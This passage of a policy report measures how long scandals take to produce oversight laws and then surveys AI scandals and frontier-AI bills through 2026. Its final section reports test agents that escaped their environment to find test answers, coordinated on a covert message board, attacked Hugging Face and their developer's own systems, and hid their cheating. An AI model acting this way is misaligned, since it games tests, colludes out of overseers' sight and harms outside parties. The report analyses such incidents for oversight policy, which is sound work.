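| Financial crisis | 15 Sep 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 | Neither | Inspection; new agency | In force, weakened |
| Snowden | 5 Jun 2013 | USA FREEDOM Act | 24 | Expiring law | Court review | Phone-records power lapsed in 2020 |
| Warrantless wiretaps | 16 Dec 2005 | FISA Amendments Act | 31 | Expiring law | Court review; certification; authorisation | Lapsed in June 2026 |
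| Foreign bribes | Apr 1975 | Foreign Corrupt Practices Act | 32 | Neither | Ban; accurate books | In force, less enforced |
| Vioxx | 30 Sep 2004 | FDA Amendments Act | 36 | Must-pass bill | Reporting; safety studies | In force, reporting poorly enforced |
| Domestic spying | 22 Dec 1974 | FISA | 46 | Neither | Court review; authorisation | In force |
| OxyContin | Early 2001 | SUPPORT Act | About 212 | Neither | Reporting | In force |
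| ChoicePoint | 14 Feb 2005 | None | 262, waiting | Neither | | |
| Equifax | 7 Sep 2017 | None | 111, waiting | Neither | | |
| Cambridge Analytica | 17 Mar 2018 | None | 105, waiting | Neither | | |
| Haugen's disclosures | 13 Sep 2021 | None | 63, waiting | Neither | | |
| FTX | 11 Nov 2022 | None | 49, waiting | Pending bill | | |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 10 Mar 2023 | None | 45, waiting | Neither | | |
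| Cambridge Analytica (California) | 17 Mar 2018 | Consumer Privacy Act | 3 | Pending ballot measure | Reporting and deletion on request | In force, strengthened |
| Payroll breach (California) | Late May 2002 | Breach-notification law | 4 | Pending bill | Reporting | In force, copied by every state |
| Snowden (EU) | 5 Jun 2013 | GDPR | 35 | Pending bill | Consent or other legal basis; reporting | In force, changes proposed |
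| Snowden (Britain) | 21 Jun 2013 | Investigatory Powers Act | 41 | Expiring law | Court review; authorisation | In force, loosened |

### How long the laws took

The 14 federal lags run from under three months to nearly 18 years. The median is 20 months, with or without the four laws from elsewhere. The mean is higher, at 34 months, only because of OxyContin.

The median of 20 months excludes the six scandals that have not yet led to a law. Including each of them for the time elapsed so far gives lower chances of a law passing within a given period.

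| Cases | Law within one year | Within two years | Within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 14 with a federal law | 29% | 64% | 93% |
| All 20 | 20% | 45% | 66% |
| The 13 that broke since 2000 | 8% | 31% | 46% |

The first two figures for all 20 scandals are simple shares, four and nine out of 20. The four-year figure needs an adjustment because Silicon Valley Bank failed less than four years ago. After 36 months, 12 scandals had produced a law and eight (40%) had not. Silicon Valley Bank drops out of the count at 45 months, which leaves seven, and one of those seven produced FISA at 46 months. The share without a law after four years is therefore 40% × 6/7, or 34%, and the chance of a law is 66%. By this calculation, known as the Kaplan-Meier method, it took 31 months, not 20, for half of the scandals to produce a law.

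These estimates are rough because nine laws in 20 cases are consistent with a true two-year rate anywhere from 26% to 66%. They also depend on judgments about individual cases. Measuring the Securities Act's lag from the 1929 crash instead of the bankers' testimony lengthens it from 3 months to 43, which lowers the one-year estimate to 15% and the two-year estimate to 40%. Treating the credit-freeze law as an adequate response to Equifax would instead raise the estimates to 25% and 50%.

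All seven of the scandals from before 2000 led to a federal law within four years. That record surely overstates how reliably Congress acted. Histories of the 1930s or the 1970s mostly cover the scandals that changed something, while people still remember the scandals of the past two decades that led to no law. Congress also passes fewer laws than it used to, and the table cannot separate the two effects. Whichever effect is larger, the 13 scandals since 2000 are the better guide for the forecast.

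None of the five most recent scandals in the table has produced a federal oversight law. The FBI's misuse of the Section 702 database, which is not in the table, led Congress to tighten the rules on searches 11 months after the court opinion describing the misuse came out. The 2023 breach at Washington's health-insurance exchange, also not in the table, led to no general law. Adding both cases would change the estimates for the full set by at most three points.

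State governments acted on several scandals when Congress did not. ChoicePoint, Equifax, Cambridge Analytica and Haugen's disclosures led to new state rules, although a court blocked California's law on the design of online services for children.

### What the laws required

The next table counts the duties in all 18 laws. One law can appear in several rows.

| Duty | Laws | Fields |
|---|---|---|
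| Reporting or disclosure | 8 | Finance, drugs, data |
| Court review | 4 | Surveillance |
| Audit or inspection | 3 | Finance, drugs |
| New agency | 3 | Finance |
| Consent or another legal basis | 3 | Data |
| Authorisation of the exposed practice | 3 | Surveillance |
| Approval before sale | 2 | Drugs |
| Certification by senior people | 2 | Finance, surveillance |

Reporting is the only duty common to three fields. It addresses concealment directly, costs the government little and leaves the product on the market. Most other duties stayed within one field, probably because legislators used a tool that already existed there. They required judges to approve intelligence wiretaps because ordinary criminal wiretaps already needed a warrant, and drug approval had a precedent in the 1902 law on vaccines. No scandal in these cases led legislators to require approval before sale in an industry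 without such a precedent.

### Which duties lasted

Sixteen of the 18 laws are still in force. The main powers of the other two, the USA FREEDOM Act and the FISA Amendments Act, lapsed under sunset clauses. Legislators have amended many of the remaining laws but repealed none outright, so a law's survival is a poor guide to how well it works. The laws differ much more in how they are enforced than in whether they survive.

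Requirements for approval before sale and for individual court orders have lasted best. Like drug approval, a court order requirement is strong because the agency cannot lawfully go ahead until a judge agrees. The requirement may even regain some of the scope it has lost. The Congressional Research Service expects that, if Congress does not revive Section 702, the government will generally need an order for each target under the 1978 rules once the current approval runs out in March 2027. Congress showed little urgency about this in the summer, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

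A ban depends on prosecutors to enforce it. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) counts seven Justice Department actions over foreign bribery in 2025, only two of them against companies, and calls that total the lowest since the firm began tracking them in 2010. The SEC had apparently disbanded its specialist unit (Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026)). By mid-July 2026, it had brought no new foreign-bribery cases that year (Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026)).

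Prosecutors still pursue some cases under the law. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) reports that the Justice Department asked a judge in May to drop charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani, but settled with the Scoular Company, a Nebraska agricultural business, early in the third quarter. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a former sales manager at the aircraft-maintenance firm BizJet pleaded guilty on 30 October, more than 14 years after the firm settled. Because the ban is permanent, the next attorney general can revive its enforcement without a vote in Congress.

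New agencies are hard to abolish but easy to weaken from within. The consumer bureau has survived two Supreme Court challenges and roughly 100 attempts by legislators to change its structure or funding, according to National Mortgage News' *It's all on the line for the CFPB in 2026*. In July, a judge approved an agreement with the staff union that puts the bureau's mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

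New members of the audit board voted in September to ease its quality-control standard for audit firms (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the change in November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The eased standard is still a new rule, so the board is adding duties as well as removing them.

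Some reporting duties have worked better than others. Securities filings and breach notices reach people who have reason to complain when one is missing or false, but few patients would notice a missing trial result.

A right to sue makes a law less dependent on any agency, but it leaves judges to decide how widely the law applies. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Salazar v. Paramount Global*, a case about applying the video-rental law to online tracking (Ervin Cohen & Jessup, *When Old Privacy Laws Hit Modern Tracking*). In October the justices seemed to favour the privacy side (Ford 2026, *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*). A ruling for that side would give a law prompted by the disclosure of Judge Bork's video rentals a wide new use almost 40 years later.

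### Victims, bills and industry

Scandals with visible victims produced laws more often. All five in which a product killed or injured people led to a federal law, compared with nine of the other 15. Three of the five and six of the 15 led to one within two years. But all five concern medicines, so the difference may be because Congress could simply give more power to an established regulator, the FDA. The law took by far the longest after OxyContin, the deadliest of the five, perhaps because the harm was gradual.

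A ready-made bill has the clearest link with speed. Proposals were pending in six cases, counting California and Europe, and all but the one in the FTX case became law. Those five took a median of four months, though the GDPR took longer. The nine laws with neither a pending bill nor a deadline took a median of 18 months. The gap widens if older ideas also count as ready-made, as they might for Enron or the Pecora hearings.

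All four cases in which the table lists an expiring law or must-pass bill produced a new law, but only after 24 to 41 months. Legislators tended to wait for the deadline. This record is partly misleading, because a must-pass bill gets noticed only when a reform is attached to it. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so one was also available for each of the six waiting scandals.

Industry unity is harder to score, and it barely applies to surveillance, where the exposed organisation is part of the government. The cases that can be scored do not support a simple rule. Accountants defeated limits on their consulting work in 2000 but failed to in 2002, when the same interests were at stake. Technology companies split over the children's safety bill that followed Haugen's disclosures, but the bill still stalled in the House.

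Whether the bill contains something the industry wants may matter more. Drug companies wanted the FDA's fees renewed in 2007 so that reviews would not slow down. Phone companies got protection from lawsuits in 2008, and technology companies in California got a statute they could hope to amend instead of a ballot measure they could not. Dodd-Frank offered the banks much less, passed on nearly party-line votes and was being weakened within a few years. This pattern comes from these same cases, so it still needs testing on others.

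### The limits of a hand-picked list

The most serious problem is that forgotten scandals are missing from the sample. If 20 more scandals had each gone at least four years without a federal law, the estimated chance of a law would fall from 20% to 10% within one year, from 45% to 23% within two, and from 66% to 33% within four. Twenty is a reasonable guess, since Hail and colleagues found more than twice as many corporate scandals as new regulations.

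The 20 cases are also not all independent. The Privacy Act, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and FISA all came out of the years around Watergate, when voters had punished one party and Congress distrusted the presidency. Snowden's leak appears three times. Because the table leaves out years without a scandal, it cannot show how many of these laws would have passed anyway.

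## AI scandals and AI laws before July 2026

None of the 20 American scandals compared above involved AI. Since January 2024, several AI scandals have led to demands for new rules. They cover a shorter period but show more directly how governments respond to AI. Most involved harm to people rather than the disclosure of a secret. The two closest to pure disclosure scandals, the leak of Meta's rules for its chatbots and the discovery of OpenAI's contracts with departing staff, had less effect on the law than the scandals over fake nude photographs.

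### Cloned voices and sexual deepfakes

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to stay at home. On 8 February, 17 days after the calls made national news, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced that AI-generated voices in robocalls were illegal. It did not need a new law because a 1991 law already restricted junk calls with artificial or recorded voices (Swenson, 2024). The FCC had been asking since November 2023 whether that law covered AI, and 26 state attorneys general had sent comments (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation*, 2024).

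The ruling was narrow because, as the Anchorage Daily News (2024) noted, scam calls with cloned voices were already illegal. It mainly made it easier for state attorneys general to bring cases. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million in September 2024, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression in June 2025. Congress has passed no law on deepfakes in elections.

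Fake sexual images did lead to a federal statute. On 2 October 2023 Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, woke to find that someone had turned one of her Instagram photos into a fake nude and posted it, according to FOX 4's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes new legislation*. Girls at a New Jersey school had a similar experience that month. In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post had more than 47 million views.

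Senator Ted Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act that June. Senator Cory Booker blocked an attempt to pass it quickly, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’* criticised him for it, naming Berry and other victims. The Senate passed the bill in December, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Cruz reintroduced it in January 2025, and the House approved it by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, almost 16 months after the Swift images and 19 months after the Aledo case.

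The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Offenders can receive up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Websites and apps that mainly host users' content must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that the criminal section mentions "digital forgeries" separately but the removal section does not. A court might therefore decide that platforms need not remove the deepfakes that prompted the law, although the definitions also support the opposite reading. Civil liberties groups worried that the deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful images without checking the complaint.

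The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The next day the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools digitally undress people in photographs. The letters threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Federal prosecutors in New York also announced two arrests under the act, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

A larger scandal broke in the first days of January 2026, before platforms had to comply, when news organisations reported that Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into X, was editing photographs to undress real women and children at users' request. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. In June 2025 Parliament had made it a crime to create such images, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until 6 February 2026. They also promised to ban nudification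 tools through a crime bill already before Parliament.

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. On 7 May, EU negotiators agreed to add a ban on nudifier apps to a package of amendments to the AI Act, and the ban reportedly takes effect on 2 December 2026 (Tech Jacks Solutions). Britain and the EU acted within months because they could use existing laws or pending bills.

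### Chatbots and teenagers

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. A California state senator introduced a companion-chatbot bill, SB 243, in January 2025. In August the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October, almost 12 months after Garcia's lawsuit and seven weeks after the Raines'. New York had already included similar but less extensive requirements in its budget law of May 2025.

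Since 1 January 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots in California have needed a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. They must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027, they must report annually to the state's suicide prevention office. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

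Some children's groups withdrew their support because legislators had weakened the bill. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared it would amount to a ban for teenagers. Legislators acted before any court had decided whether a chatbot caused a death. Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026.

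The Meta leak was a disclosure scandal in the strict sense. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document that allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies within two weeks. In September the FTC ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. In October Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

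None of this produced a federal statute that year. The leak helped SB 243 in the bill's last weeks, but no law addressed the concealment, for example by requiring companies to publish their rules for chatbots. Meta had immediately withdrawn the worst passages, and the document recorded what chatbots were permitted to do rather than what they had done to a particular child.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

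On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. OpenAI released former employees from these terms within a week. In July whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke an SEC rule against discouraging people from reporting to the agency. The rule dates from the Dodd-Frank Act.

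That rule only helps people who report securities violations. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report illegal conduct, but a company could train a dangerous model without breaking any law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this argument in an open letter in June 2024.

California partly filled the gap with SB 53, a law on frontier developers that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, 16 months after the Vox story. It protects employees who assess or manage safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to a superior, the state attorney general or a federal authority, even if the company has broken no law. Companies cannot use contracts to forbid such reports, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for them.

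SB 53 does not protect most other staff or anyone who goes to the press. The Vox story exposed agreements that restricted public criticism, a related problem that SB 53 does not address. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill on AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

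### Frontier laws without a catastrophe

The rest of SB 53 belongs to a group of laws that no disaster prompted. The first was the EU's AI Act, proposed in 2021 and adopted in 2024. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers of the most powerful models must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches a year later.

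The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is a weak point, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Legislators wrote it for finished AI systems and did not adapt it to the models inside them. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude many cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts. It is also uncertain whether the act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

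These gaps already mattered in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office.

In California, Senator Scott Wiener first proposed a more demanding law, SB 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors, and it would have let the attorney general sue over serious harm. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener built these ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Wiener's return with a revised bill fits Kingdon's account of policy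 entrepreneurs.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

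The threshold for reporting is high. The Institute for Law & AI points out that three of the law's four categories of incident apply only after physical harm has occurred. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, only if the theft leads to death or injury. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to judge. An agent could therefore break out of its test environment and attack another company without triggering a report. When a report is due, a "short and plain" description is enough.

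New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Large developers with revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, also effective from the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Both states largely copied California's disclosure model, but Illinois restored the audit requirement that California had dropped after the veto.

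Opponents have tried to preempt state AI laws. In 2025 the House included a ten-year moratorium on them in a large tax and spending bill. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, treats this as a sign of how divided legislators are over AI. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and the department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury. The Colorado law is a different kind of law from the frontier laws, but a ruling for xAI could encourage challenges to them.

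### Which harms led to new duties

The table gives the first binding response to each scandal.

| Scandal | Trigger date | First binding responses | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned Biden voice | 22 Jan 2024 | FCC ruling | 17 days |
| Sexual deepfakes | Late Jan 2024 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | 16 months |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | 17 May 2024 | Whistleblower section of SB 53 | 16 months |
| Chatbots and teenage suicide | Oct 2024 | New York budget law; California's SB 243 | 7 months; 12 months |
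| Meta's chatbot rules | 14 Aug 2025 | None aimed at the concealment | |
| Grok's sexual images | Early Jan 2026 | British offence in force; EU agreement on a ban | 1 month; 4 months |

Congress passed a statute after only one of the six AI scandals. That scandal is among the four that broke more than two years ago, and one in four is close to the 31% two-year rate for the older scandals since 2000. With so few cases, this is only a rough check on the earlier estimate.

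Legislators responded fastest to harms that people could recognise without knowing how AI works. A fake nude of a schoolgirl is plainly wrong, and almost every state already had a law on sharing real ones. Many large platforms supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which required them to remove images they did not want to defend. The duties in the chatbot laws, such as referring people to a crisis line, were also familiar. Legislators could pass all these measures without having to decide how dangerous AI models are or who should inspect them.

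Scandals about what companies knew had weaker results. The laws that require frontier developers to disclose risks came mainly from expert advice, persistent sponsors and states copying one another. Their sponsors could bargain with the industry for months without an angry public demanding more, which helps explain why the laws rely on reporting rather than approval before release.

### Export controls as oversight

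The executive branch took the strongest American action against an AI model before July 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an order requiring agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for frontier developers to work with the government before releasing models (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Developers could offer the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as a rejection of "an FDA for AI", but notes that the order also called for a government benchmark of dangerous capabilities, which any such regulator would need.

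Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including foreign employees working in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the company's most capable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Another American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and reach the models' hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

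Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the danger, saying the company had seen the method find only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in a statute.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on procedures for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept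 the right to reimpose the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

Just Security, writing about the June order, argued that a mandatory scheme with no statute behind it would quickly fail in court. Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Officials often use such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

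It was also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote access to software is not an export. A pending bill would extend the law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. In July a senior Commerce official told a House committee that no other agency had formally reviewed the action and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global (2026)).

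The best argument for this kind of oversight is its speed, since the government stopped access to two models within hours, which no incident-reporting law could have done. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though strongly critical, accepts that the intervention may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that officials now decide which models can be released without published standards or a clear right of appeal, and could use that power against companies they dislike. OpenAI waited for government approval before releasing GPT-5.6 widely in July, although the framework was supposed to be voluntary.

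The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

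## The Hugging Face incident and the response to it

On 21 July 2026, three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents for hacking ability, and they had escaped from their isolated environment to look for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. On 23 July, members of the House introduced two bills on the most capable AI systems. Neither had become law by 6 December.

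### How the public found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published a *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model the system used. The intruders had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

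The incident was at first mainly a cybersecurity story. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. OpenAI's admission the next day made it a story about a developer losing control of its models. The best trigger date is therefore 21 July, although 16 July is also defensible. By 6 December, four and a half months had passed.

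OpenAI (2026) revised its account several times. On 21 July it blamed a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it said that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. In its first statement, OpenAI described the agents as fixated on a narrow testing goal. By late August, it had found that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and information for the group.

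Other companies pressed for these details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI executives and asked them to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defences. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research released a separate investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

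The scale became clearer on 30 September, when METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a message board that agents had set up without permission, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Painter said the agents then spent days trying to hide that they had cheated.

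### What OpenAI knew before the attack

Warning signs had appeared inside OpenAI about two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in training left the first message for other agents on 12 May. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but in late May an internal team saw one of them using the message board and some reaching the internet.

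On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service, and it failed. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders handling the problem did not know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered, so they allowed the tests to resume. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 and 12 July.

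OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face's notice. Staff linked the alert to the break-in on 20 July, and the company told Hugging Face and the public the following day. From 13 to 19 July the agents had also been attacking OpenAI's own networks, where they gained full control of a research cluster.

On this account, the failure was that one OpenAI team had seen the early signs, but the people responsible for security did not learn of them or grasp their importance. OpenAI did not hide an attack it knew about, but the incident still fits the definition of a disclosure scandal, which includes dangers that an organisation failed to notice. The evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI, however. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check what the agents had done, and METR and Redwood studied the models' behaviour,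 not how managers handled the warnings. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the processes behind its response. No congressional committee has tested its account by questioning the people involved, as Ferdinand Pecora did with the bankers in 1933.

### The two House bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July. The same day, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Both bills were based on text written before Hugging Face's notice. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft of Lieu's bill is dated 13 July. The FRONTIER Act came from a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had published on 4 June. The introduction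 of the bills soon after OpenAI's admission is therefore no evidence that Congress can write an AI law quickly.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | All developers of such models, with more duties for larger ones |
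| Main duties | Ability to shut systems down; incident reports | Safety frameworks; audits; outside verification; incident reports |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who can order a shutdown | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| Maximum daily penalty | $2 million, or $20 million for defying an order | $1 million, or $10 million for defying an order |
| State AI laws | Not preempted | Preempted on three subjects |

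The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to be able to stop a system running, cut off particular users or shut the system down completely. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules within 90 days. After a serious incident, the department could order any of these measures, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The department would then check that the company had complied, if necessary by inspecting its premises. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

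The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much longer and has three levels of duties. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model at release and report critical safety incidents to the government. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with a new under secretary of commerce. The largest, with at least $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

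An auditor would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, while the licensed assessor would judge whether the framework was good enough. The assessor would report at least every six months, with a signed certification that the report was accurate. If the assessor found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. This resembles the system that Sarbanes-Oxley created for company accounts, in which private firms do the checking and a public body oversees them. It also has a similar weakness, because the developer chooses its assessor. The bill would let the government revoke the licence of an assessor that was too close to the industry or whose methods had become obsolete.

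The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written reasons and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could get a hearing within weeks, but a court could normally review the matter only after the final order. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

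This would also become the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials issued an order like the one Anthropic received in June on those grounds, the developer could go to court to block it. Officials might avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as access by foreign governments. The provision still offers developers protection they lack now, and the laws in the historical record that gave industry something it wanted tended to pass more easily.

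### A gap in the Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face incident. It covers an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they escaped. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the government's new shutdown power. The exclusion does have a sensible purpose, since companies might test less if they had to report every failure they provoked.

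A regulator could argue the opposite. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's live systems were outside OpenAI's control, so the test arguably ended once the agents got out. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments, and OpenAI could argue that Congress deliberately applied that condition only to red-teaming. Deleting the phrase would solve most of the problem, because the bill covers any system that conceals its actions from monitoring, however little damage results.

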